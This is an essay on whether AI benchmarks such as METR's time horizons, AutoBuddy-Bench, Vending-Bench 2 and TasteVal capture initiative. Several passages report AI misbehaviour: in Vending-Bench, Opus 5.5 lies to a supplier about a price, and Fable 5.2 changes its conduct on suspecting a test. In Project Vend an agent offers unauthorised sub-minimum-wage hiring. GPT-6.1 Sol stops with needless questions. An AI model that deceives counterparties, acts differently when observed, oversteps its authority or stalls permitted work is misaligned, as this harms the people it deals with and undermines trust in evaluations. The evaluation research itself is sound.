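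Improving an idea in conversation is a modest form of initiative, like the assembly worker's warning about the cables. A success rate for delegated tasks leaves out such contributions because nobody delegated them. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its figures. Infobae reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning that it could do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without human involvement. A high-level prompt leaves more for the AI to work out than a GDPval request does, but a person has still chosen the task and remains available to answer questions.

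### Whether real work refutes the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that figures like OpenAI's show that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. On tasks inside the companies, the 80% time horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Naam compares these with the horizons expected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models that METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with every five points on the index. The expected horizons are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

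Naam is right that nobody should use METR's chart to predict how long a task they can hand to an agent at work. But the 33-fold gap is between OpenAI's data and a projection, because METR had not measured these models' time horizons that way. The longest 80% time horizon Naam takes from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure. Newer models presumably have longer time horizons, so the true gap is uncertain.

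Much of the 33-fold gap may come from how fast insiders work. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues, which took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes, close to the task lengths Naam discusses. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long OpenAI's own researchers would need, dividing 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about 2 to 7 times. Naam accepts that expert speed matters but argues that it accounts for at most a tenfold difference. METR's evidence covers only a few issues, so it can't settle how much of the gap expert speed explains.

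Expert speed and missing context are related, since maintainers are fast partly because they know the project, but they call for different responses. Faster typing and recall of commands change only the time assigned to the task and don't put the agent at a disadvantage. But if experts are faster because they know why an earlier experiment failed, an agent without that knowledge may choose the wrong approach.

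Broken tools and impossible requests can lower an agent's 80% time horizon much more than its 50% time horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 120 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes, so its odds of success are 120 divided by the task's length in minutes. Now suppose that 15% of its tasks fail regardless of length, because a tool breaks or nobody could do what the researcher asked. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the agent must succeed on 0.80/0.85 = 94% of the remaining tasks. Those are odds of 16 to 1, which correspond to tasks of 120/16 = 7.5 minutes. Its 80% time horizon therefore falls from 30 minutes to 7.5, while its 50% time horizon falls from 120 minutes to 84.

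Naam knows about this problem and raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for tool errors and for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. The allowance is sensible for comparing skill at clear tasks, but it also removes some of the most interesting evidence about initiative, because a good colleague asks what an ambiguous request means. Asking might even lower an agent's unaided success rate, if the researcher's answer counts as an intervention.

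Stricter standards could widen the gap as well. METR's scoring programs accept any solution that passes, while a researcher may reject working code that nobody else could maintain. TechRadar mentions that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. OpenAI's classifier may be more or less lenient than a researcher, and it affects every success rate in the data.

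Naam's other main claim is that progress on real work is much slower than the charts predict. At 80% success, OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend. The choice of 80% matters here too. We can use METR's formula to estimate both time horizons roughly from OpenAI's two groups of tasks, if we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their typical lengths. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 on the shorter tasks and 0.15 on the longer ones, so they halved when length doubled and β was about 1. In October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, which gives a flatter curve with a β of about 0.66.

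| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% time horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% time horizon hardly changed, because most of the improvement was on long tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are less reliable, since they extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, and OpenAI's warning about which tasks researchers delegate applies to both rows. Even so, OpenAI's data are compatible with rapid progress on long tasks and slow progress in reliability. Naam's conclusion depends heavily on which of these two kinds of progress one cares about.

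The gap in level is smaller at a 50% success rate too. If the best models have a time horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, that is 18 times the two hours and 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October figures. The difference between contractors and maintainers could just about explain the whole gap. If METR's human times were off by as much as ErnestScribbler considered, the gap would be 2.3 times larger or smaller.

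Differences of this size between kinds of work are not unusual. Time horizons are also much shorter for tasks that depend on vision. In its January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, so its tasks are not a random sample of anyone's working week. Naam's figures therefore show that a common use of the chart is mistaken, but not that METR is wrong about the well-specified tasks it tests. Naam allows that the charts may be "narrowly correct" about those.

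These figures also can't show how good the agents are at initiative, because a researcher chose every task and judged that an agent might manage it. Researchers probably left out some tasks because they were too vague to explain. An agent that had to find its own work would face those tasks too, along with many that weren't worth doing.

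## Tests in which the AI must find problems or choose its next step

OpenAI and METR measured how well agents did tasks that a person had already decided were worth doing. Other researchers leave more of that decision to the AI. For example, they hide work in an employee's mailbox or put an agent in charge of a shop for a year. These tests come closer to measuring initiative, but their scores are harder to interpret.

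### Why initiative is hard to score

It would be hard to grade the analyst who noticed that customers who join at a discount tend to leave in their fourth month. The analyst could reasonably test the idea, ask the marketing team about it, or write it down and finish the overdue forecast. A grader whose answer key contained only one of these would mark sensible work as wrong. Any benefit would come months later. Leaving the matter alone may even be the best choice, but a grader couldn't tell an analyst who decided to do that from one who never noticed the pattern, because neither would hand in anything about it.

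The instructions also make initiative hard to test. Asking the AI to find a problem in a set of files tells it that a problem exists, where to look and that the problem is worth spending time on. But if the examiner says nothing, it may take weeks for anything worth noticing to come up.

Test designers can get around these difficulties, but each method has a drawback. They can plant one problem with one right answer, which makes scoring easy but the workplace artificial. They can also score only a final result, such as money earned. The agent can then use any strategy, but designers can't tell from the score which of its decisions were good.

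### One hidden problem and 25 possible actions

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) presents PROBE, a benchmark of 1,000 test cases with planted problems, set in imaginary workplaces. In each case, the agent gets about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents, and a description of an employee's priorities, colleagues and working habits. Some of the documents contain evidence of a "bottleneck", such as client documentation that nobody has delivered. The agent has to pick out those documents, describe the problem, choose one of about 25 actions and fill in its details.

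Only one action counts as right. For the missing documentation, the right action might be to email a reminder to the person who owes it. Rewriting the document or complaining to management would score zero, though a real manager might do either. The right action earns full marks if it includes every critical detail, such as the recipient and the deadline, and half marks if it includes most of them.

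GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best in October 2025, with 40% on this final step. Both models are now several generations old, so the score is mainly of historical interest, but the pattern of errors may be more lasting. When agents identified the problem correctly but still got the action wrong, only about 10% of the errors came from choosing the wrong action. More often, the agents left out or garbled details. When they failed to identify the problem, they usually had the wrong root cause.

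Three people with degrees in mathematics or computer science also tried some of the cases, with the material cut from about 108,000 tokens to 1,000. They averaged 71% on describing the problem and 67% on the action. One scored 86% on the descriptions and another 46%, so some of the official answers may have been far from obvious.

PROBE tests part of choosing what to work on, because the agent has to find the problem itself. But the agent is told that there is a problem and that a single action will solve it, so it never has to decide whether to act. Pasternak and colleagues list deciding when to act as an unsolved problem.

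### A request in a simulated office

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) went further by making the agent carry out the work it finds. Its benchmark, AutoBuddy-Bench, simulates six months at a company and contains 120 tasks for 44 employees. The paper's example task starts with three training runs at an AI lab.

The simulator generates the runs and a rule that the lab may compare runs only if they used the same training data. Run B has the lowest loss, a measure of error, but it used more data than the others. Run A is the best of the comparable runs. A program works out from these facts that the lab should promote Run A and hides this answer from the agent.

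Next, the simulator produces an engineer's mail, chats, calendar and files as they would look on a particular day. They contain a request for a decision about the runs, along with a colleague's task, a question that somebody has already answered and an automated notice.

The agent has to work out what the engineer does, then look for requests, promises, follow-ups and action items from meetings. Its instructions don't mention training runs. At this stage it can read everything but can't change anything. It writes a list of tasks and cites the records behind each one. It gets credit for finding this task if it cites the message that contains the request.

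A new session then starts, in which the agent can send messages and edit files. It has its own notes on the task but no official description. It checks which data each run used and emails the lab's lead to recommend Run A. A program compares the workspace before and after the session and passes the agent if the right recommendation reached the right person. An email recommending Run B would fail, even if it were well argued. A correct answer in the wrong place also fails. GPT-5.6 Sol once scored zero because it posted a correct list of failed jobs in a chat instead of emailing it as requested.

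AutoBuddy-Bench is a much fuller test than PROBE, and it doesn't need an AI judge. But somebody had already noticed that the lab needed a decision and had asked the engineer for it. The researchers also run an automatic check that every request states what its answer depends on. The benchmark tests whether an agent can keep up with an employee's commitments to other people, which are a large part of many roles, but not whether the agent would have suggested comparing the runs if nobody had asked.

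Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 17 models. It found 95% of the tasks and earned 74% of the available credit on those it found, for an overall score of 0.698. Weak models mostly failed to find tasks, while the strongest models mostly lost credit in carrying them out.

The overall score has no penalty for work that the agent should have left alone. Grok 4.7 found 113 of the 120 tasks but also listed 74 that it shouldn't have, including 68 requests that somebody had already dealt with. The benchmark records these mistakes under precision but never makes the agent act on them. To see how much this matters, let S be the overall score, F the number of mistaken tasks and c the cost of each mistake as a fraction of what a needed task is worth. A score that included the cost would be roughly

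S − cF/120.

The last column of the table applies this formula, which is not in the paper, with c = 0.25.

| Model | Tasks missed | Mistaken tasks | Overall score | Score if each mistake costs a quarter of a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 53 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 7 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.7 | 7 | 74 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 7 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
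| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 13 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Opus 5 looks almost as good as Opus 5.5 until mistakes are penalized. The right penalty, c, depends on how a company uses the agent. If an employee reads the list first and deletes the mistakes, c is close to zero. If the agent acts immediately, c could be much higher, since about 17 of Opus 5's mistakes per run were requests meant for colleagues.

Each of the 94 workspaces also contains at least one of the 120 tasks, so an empty list from the agent is always wrong.

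### When a question is worth asking

GPT-6.1 Sol missed fewer tasks than any other model but came seventh overall, largely because it often stopped to ask a question or report that it was blocked. It did so in 41% of its attempts to carry out a task, compared with 7.3% for Opus 5.5.

Many of these questions seem unnecessary. Employees sometimes received two requests about the same account on the same day, and models asked which one to follow when they could have done both. On three tasks about a risk ledger, GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask in every run, while Opus 5.5 got full marks in all nine of its runs.

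In the example of the database and the website, knowing which repair the firm needs raises the expected value of the work from 6 to 10, so a worker should ask when the interruption would lose the firm less than 4. But if the unneeded repair were worth 9 instead of 2, guessing would produce 9.5 on average, and the answer would add only 0.5. A good colleague asks only when the answer would make the work much more valuable.

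Requests in AutoBuddy-Bench already contain what the agent needs, so asking a question can only lower its score. This makes the benchmark a good test for needless questions, but it can't detect an agent that guesses when it should have asked. The Remote Labor Index can't either, because it bans questions. A test of both mistakes would need some requests that lack important information, and someone to supply it. AutoBuddy-Bench has neither, and a model trained to do well on it might learn never to ask.

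Other recent benchmarks focus on needs the user hasn't mentioned. *ProactBench* (2026) runs ten-turn conversations between the assistant being tested and an AI playing the user. The assistant passes if it raises an unstated consequence of something the user said. A question about something the user already mentioned counts as "reactive clarification" and doesn't pass. By this rule, the analyst who hears "Customer losses look odd, look into it" would get no credit for asking what looks odd, although that is the most useful question. The rule makes sense for measuring anticipation, but it excludes the most common reason for asking a question at work, which is to clarify something already mentioned.

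*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) takes questions that require several facts and uses the known steps to the answer to define what the agent needs to find out. This avoids relying on an AI judge's opinion of which questions are useful. The paper's training method rewards a question that uncovers an unstated need early, even if the final answer would have been the same. However, all the needs come from puzzles with known solutions, which don't include the needs of a head of sales who hasn't decided what a report is for.

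*Anticipate and Learn* (2026) measures initiative whose value appears only later by specifying the user's future needs in advance. Each of its 200 scenarios contains a fact sheet and an ordered list of things the user will need, so the evaluator can see whether information the assistant offers early saves the user effort later. This works only for predictable needs, whereas some of the most valuable initiative at work concerns things nobody expected.

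### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has the agent run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent starts with $500 and an outdoor machine in San Francisco, and it pays $2 a day for the location. It learns from its instructions that the company it works for won't help and that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. The instructions give the address of its storage space but don't list the products to sell, the prices to charge or the suppliers to use.

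The agent starts by searching the internet for wholesalers and emailing them. Some quote absurd prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing on a deal, and even the honest ones try to get as much money as they can. Orders arrive at the storage space, sometimes late. The agent then has to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A good supplier may go out of business mid-year, and customers may write to demand refunds.

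The score is the bank balance, usually averaged over five runs. Unsold stock adds nothing to the score, so the agent should stop reordering early enough to sell what it has. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

In Andon Labs' test, the agent runs a business for a simulated year and chooses what to work on, such as finding a new supplier or restocking an empty shelf. It also has to plan, negotiate and follow through. An agent can score well with a clever strategy that Andon Labs never thought of. Its goal is clear, however, because it is a single number.

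GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7, $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $5,422 for Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. If that is right, GPT-6 Astra earns about a quarter of what it could, but the $63,000 is not what a person earned on the test.

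Older models failed more dramatically. In one run of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the first version of the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly treated an order as delivered and couldn't stock the machine. It sent emails announcing that the business was closing, then complained about unauthorised fees when the daily charges continued. Checking the storage space would have prevented this. Andon Labs now finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

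A bank balance doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Opus 5.5 once paid $1.35 per soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price, and the saving raised the agent's score. *AutoVend* (2026), a similar benchmark, points out that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Some newer business simulations therefore try to trace gains and losses to particular actions or score several aspects of the business separately.

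Vending-Bench 2 also ranks models very differently from the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many of the Index's freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, but a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that it came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. Running a business may take abilities that finishing a commission doesn't. Fable 5.2 may also have done badly because it knew it was in a test. It recalled details from the benchmark's paper, suspected that a supplier's collapse was a set-up and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. An agent may run a shop differently if it thinks its customers are fake, so the result is poor evidence of how Fable 5.2 would manage a real business. Fable 5.1 also did badly, though, so suspicion of the test may not fully explain the result.

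### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also had Claude run a real shop. It began in 2025 as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude was responsible for the shop's stock and prices and for keeping the business solvent. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the instructions, which described the shop as a machine that Claude owned and told Claude to make a profit by selling popular products. They also gave the machine's capacity and advised against ordering much more than it could hold.

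Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money at first but largely stopped having unprofitable weeks after it got newer models and better tools. Much of the improvement came from procedures. The early shopkeeper answered requests for new products with low prices and optimistic delivery dates. Anthropic then instructed it to research both before replying, and its prices and delivery times became more realistic. Instructions to check its work had similarly helped GPT-5 on GDPval.

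Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive to stop the shopkeeper from giving so much away. The chief executive set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and had the same blind spots.

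Some of the shopkeeper's failures would be hard to produce in a simulation. After an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. The offer was an unrequested attempt to help the shop, but it was bad initiative. In another case, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until a staff member told them that American law forbids it.

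These experiments don't produce a clean score. Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions during the year, and employees got bored with trying to trick the shopkeeper, which also helped profits. People stocked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble, so the profits weren't all the agents' doing. A new set of customers could undo much of the progress. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that a version of the shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, with ruinous results. The models in these trials date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current models would do.

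The AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and an open-ended goal such as raising money for charity. The agents have to divide the work and decide what would help. But when they succeed, one agent's contribution is hard to separate from those of the other agents and the people they deal with.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* goes furthest in leaving the choice of work to the AI. Each agent invents a business, such as one that sells funeral programmes, and tries to earn more than the other agents by selling to real customers. In a tally of 15 of these businesses, ten had sold nothing and the other five had made 12 sales between them. All 15 had lost money, about $2,700 in total.

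The tally is not final, and many human businesses also lose money at first. For a long time, an idea that will never work can look the same as one that needs another three months. Vending-Bench 2 avoids this delay by simulating a year, but its customers buy according to rules its designers wrote, so it tests an idea less well than real customers do.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Research leaves many choices open, and a program can often measure the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It tests the last two on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model.

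The AI under test, called the Researcher, gets the problem, some data and the goal of scoring as high as possible on a hidden test set. It decides which experiment to run and describes it in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The Researcher reads the report and chooses what to try next. This continues until it has used 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours have passed. Since the same agent programs for every Researcher, none can win simply by writing better code.

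Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and kept the best attempt. They compare the Researcher with this expert by the computing time each needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours / Researcher's hours.

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a given score divided by the time the Researcher took to reach it, where that score is the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert finishes with the lower score after 40 hours and the Researcher reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. The multipliers are then combined using geometric means over repeated runs and over tasks.

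Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needs about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert does in 40. This result covers seven tasks because the model refused one. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, measured against the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, possibly because improvements get harder to find late in a run. If the expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny gain, a model that does only slightly better overall may pass the expert's final score in half the time. So a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that Opus 5.5's final results are 2.3 times as good as the expert's.

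This method solves the problem of multiple good actions, because any experiment is fine if it leads to a better score. But it needs a score that a program can calculate quickly, and real research often has none. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher was told that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts knew how the scoring worked.

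In almost every run of these versions, the models built their own tests to measure progress, which is a good example of initiative within a task. Opus 5.0, the newer model, was better at this. It often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly tested itself on a part of its training data that it had set aside, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

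The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it couldn't easily distinguish real improvements from random variation.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None of these, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component that was new to the research literature. The experts and the better models mostly combined known methods. The tasks may not have required invention, or 40 hours may have been too short for it.

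TasteVal doesn't test the ability to pick a problem, although its own definition of taste lists that ability first. A Researcher might choose excellent experiments for making a model slightly more accurate without asking whether anyone needs the extra accuracy. METR's task of designing new AI evaluations leaves more of that judgement to the model, but experts have to grade the results by hand.

### Looking without being told to look

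| Part of initiative | PROBE | AutoBuddy-Bench | Vending-Bench 2 | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to work on | Finding one hidden problem | Finding what an employee owes others | Daily priorities within one business | The next experiment, on a fixed problem |
| Turning an unclear request into a definite task | Working out the problem's cause and who is involved | Little, since requests are complete | Almost nothing, since the goal is a number | Mainly in the versions with unknown scoring |
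| Planning the steps | A single action | Several steps | A simulated year | Up to 40 hours of computing |
| Consulting other people | Nothing | Sending messages, but no answers to questions | Suppliers and customers, but no boss | Nothing beyond working with the coding agent |
| Follow-through | Nothing | Checking the work before finishing | The whole year | Learning from results and deciding which to trust |

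In all four tests, the agent's instructions are to look for work or to improve something. An agent that finds every request in a mailbox when told to search might never open the mailbox without that instruction. The secretary Frese and Fay describe found a better travel discount while booking trips as part of her job, without being told to look for savings.

Some researchers have tried to remove this hint. Chen and colleagues mention two benchmarks, ProactiveBench and ProAgentBench, that test when an agent should offer help based on what a user is doing. An agent can do badly on these tests by interrupting too often, as it would in an office. But the tests only cover help with work the user has already started, which is narrower than noticing what a business needs.

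A GDPval-style test could also include a hidden fault in an ordinary task. The analyst's files on third-quarter losses might show that the firm had charged some customers twice, though the brief didn't mention it. Graders could credit an AI that pointed this out. They would also need many similar files with no fault, or a model could do well by adding a list of suspicions to every report. And a model that suspects a test, as Fable 5.2 did with its vending machine, may search the files because tests often contain traps. Finding the double charges would then be weak evidence that it would look for them in ordinary work.

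## Whether the omission matters

An employer might not care whether an AI would report the double charges without being told to look for them, because the employer can tell it to look. There are four main arguments that leaving initiative out of a test may be harmless, or even sensible.

### People can supply the goals

Most employees don't choose their own goals either. For example, a manager decides that the company needs a new booking page and gives a designer the brief. If an AI can make the page, the manager can give it the same brief, and the company still gets what it wanted. A test that made the AI guess what the company needed might even give misleading results, because few buyers would leave that decision to a supplier.

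The argument is right about buyers. Someone who already has a complete brief for a floor plan needs to know whether the AI can draw it, and the Remote Labor Index is more useful to them than a test of initiative would be. It is less convincing about how much work AI can take over. Choosing, specifying and checking work also takes time, and faster production doesn't shorten it. Suppose people spend a share s of their time on these activities and the rest on production, and AI makes production k times as fast. Their total output then grows by a factor of

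1/(s + (1 − s)/k).

If s is 20% and production becomes ten times as fast, output grows 3.6 times. If production becomes a thousand times as fast, output grows only about five times, because the work that took 20% of the time now takes nearly all of it. GDPval's figures suggest a similar limit. Its experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an AI's version, so a professional who reviewed everything could work at most 3.7 times as fast, even if the AI never failed and nobody had to write a brief.

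Managers could check less. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss responsible for too many activities has little time to learn about each one and so approves whatever subordinates propose. A manager who signs off on hundreds of AI deliverables a week would be in this position. The manager would still formally set the goals, but the AI's interpretation of them would increasingly determine what the company did.

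The same bottleneck affects very small tasks. In *Where is my ten-minute AGI?*, written when the best models had time horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI asks why people still write their own emails, even though most take far less time than that. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) People still do so partly because time horizons vary between fields and shrink when a task requires high reliability. Extending METR's curve to a 99% success rate would have cut a one-hour time horizon to less than a minute, though METR considers such extrapolations unreliable.

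Real tasks also come bundled with other tasks and with context. The essay's writer went through some emails from the previous year. One was about a possible job, and an AI could not have answered it without knowing the writer's schedule and whether the writer wanted the job. Another followed up on a conversation that an AI would not have heard. A third asked for advice about working in Epoch's field, which required knowing firsthand what the work is like.

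Some of these obstacles have since become smaller. Agents can now read calendars and mailboxes, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 95% of the tasks hidden in AutoBuddy-Bench's simulated offices. But if the writer hasn't decided whether they want the job, an agent can't find the answer in their mailbox. It can draft both replies, but the writer still has to choose one. Epoch AI also accepts that some people underuse AI, so the fact that people still write their own emails is only weak evidence of a limit on what AI can do.

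Dividing the work more finely doesn't remove the bottleneck. Epoch AI calls it absurd to conclude that an AI that could do every one-second task could do every job. Any job could in principle be split into one-second pieces, but the pieces would depend heavily on one another's context, and it would be hard to tell which piece had caused a failure. Whoever split up the report on third-quarter losses would have to understand the whole report, supply the right facts for each piece and put the results together. This managerial work gets harder as the pieces get smaller.

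A defender of the argument could reply that AI will soon write the briefs and check the results too. It may, although in July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's automated judge still accepted more than twice as many deliverables as people did. But this reply gives up the original claim, because if AI gets past the bottleneck by choosing, specifying and checking work, it becomes important to measure those abilities, and the three benchmarks mostly don't measure them.

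### Anyone can ask for initiative

A manager who wants initiative from an agent can tell it to "find what needs doing and do it". Employees receive much the same instruction when they accept a role, and people still credit them with initiative. The agent's owner can have a program send the instruction every morning. If the agent then finds useful work and does it well, it hardly matters that the agent would have sat idle without the message. On this view, initiative is ordinary ability applied to a broad instruction, so a benchmark that measures ability leaves out very little.

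GDPval's file-inspection experiment gives this argument some support, because a few lines of general instructions got GPT-5 to check its files nearly every time.

The experiment also shows that an agent's ability differs from its tendency to use that ability. Let q be the chance that an agent looks for problems without being told to, and a the chance that it deals with a problem well once it is looking. A test that tells the agent to look measures a, but when an employer gives no such instruction, the chance that the agent deals with a problem well is about q × a. GPT-5's q for checking its files was about 15%, which a test that always included the instruction could not have measured.

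An employer can raise q only for behaviour that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's researchers knew what to ask for because they had seen the black squares in the PDFs. A broad instruction is supposed to cover the problems that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't specify how far to search, whose priorities count, or which problems are worth a colleague's time. Even an able new employee would probably do poorly if told to "find what needs doing" on the first morning, but would do much better after six months of learning what the company cared about.

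Telling an agent to look for problems also makes it report more things that aren't problems. Suppose the subscription firm has 200 files, four of which contain serious faults. An agent told to search finds 90% of the faults but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound files. On average, it reports 3.6 real faults and 19.6 false alarms, so somebody wastes time checking about five out of six reports. An agent without that instruction might mention only the two most obvious faults, and the firm might prefer that. Opus 5 raised many such false alarms in AutoBuddy-Bench.

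So the argument is right that most employers should care more about a than about q, since they control the instructions. But they need to know a for broad instructions, in a workplace where most files are fine, and a score on well-specified tasks is a poor substitute. The value of q matters most when nobody can give the instruction. A small business that commissions its first set of accounts doesn't know what an accountant should warn it about. The same is true of risks from AI, where people want to know what a system will do that nobody told it to do.

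### General ability may carry over

Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier tools because its abilities are general. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but those people then learned other work that the calculator could not do. An AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of people's general cognitive skills, and so could learn new jobs as they appeared. If that is right, no benchmark needs to test initiative separately, because an AI good enough to complete every project would also have the judgement to choose projects.

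The condition about overfitting is important. A system overfits when it does well on a test by learning features of that test that don't hold elsewhere, like a student who memorises last year's answers. The Remote Labor Index protects against the simplest version of this by keeping 230 of its 240 projects private, and nobody can find the project descriptions with a search engine. But a model can also overfit in a subtler way, because AI companies can train it on thousands of other tasks that have a clear brief and a definite deliverable. It could become excellent at such tasks without getting much better at work that has no brief, and testing it on private projects would not reveal this.

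The argument also starts from an AI that can do all remote work, which the Remote Labor Index doesn't test. The index excludes work such as project management and open-ended contractor roles, in which people have to decide what needs doing. Even a perfect score therefore wouldn't show that an AI able to do work with a brief could also do work without one, which the argument depends on.

The evidence on whether ability carries over is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends when it estimated time horizons in fields other than software, though the horizons differed greatly in length. Agents also improved about as fast on METR's messier tasks as on its tidier ones. But Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects and far behind it at running a simulated vending machine. As models improve, they tend to get better at most things, but a model's lead in one kind of work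 doesn't reliably carry over to another.

Epoch AI gives chess as a historical example of a misleading test, because a similar analysis would have given the computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days. A satirical post, *METR Time Horizon 2.0*, makes the same point with Microsoft Excel. On 23 tasks chosen for the purpose, Excel has an 80% time horizon of 6.5 hours, more than double that of Claude Mythos Preview, and a 50% time horizon of 54 working weeks.

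The joke works because length alone doesn't make a task a test of general ability. But the comparison with METR is limited, because Excel's success depends on whether a task is a calculation and hardly at all on how long the task takes a person. If a working week is 40 hours, Excel's 50% time horizon is about 330 times its 80% one. That gives a β of about 0.24 in METR's formula, compared with 0.8 to 1 for the models in METR's original study. Human time predicts AI models' success on METR's tasks much better, which is some evidence that the tasks measure more than one narrow ability.

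#### Witkin's criticism of METR's tasks

Witkin thinks METR's tasks can't support conclusions like these at all. Some of the criticism concerns overfitting. About a third of the tasks in the HCAST collection have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks that METR used and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. A model that remembers a solution hasn't shown planning or general ability. Witkin also argues that METR should have led with its results on the messier half of its tasks, where no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. However, that figure comes from the original study, which tested models that are now very old.

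Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human times. METR recruited most of its contractors through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour. Only the fastest contractor on a task could earn a speed bonus, so Witkin argues that most of them made more money by working slowly. The pay scheme also gave them a reason to give up early. Both effects are possible, since a contractor might quickly abandon a hard task and work slowly on an easy one.

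If METR's human completion times were all too long by the same factor, the trend would not change. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven. An expert might save far more time on a long task than on a short one, so METR's long tasks may be much shorter than they look, and AI may be improving more slowly than the chart suggests.

Only a severe distortion would change the picture much. Suppose a task that METR lists as 100 times as long as another would really take an expert only ten times as long, and that the same compression applies to the whole scale. Each doubling on METR's chart would then represent half a doubling, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months, which would still be rapid progress.

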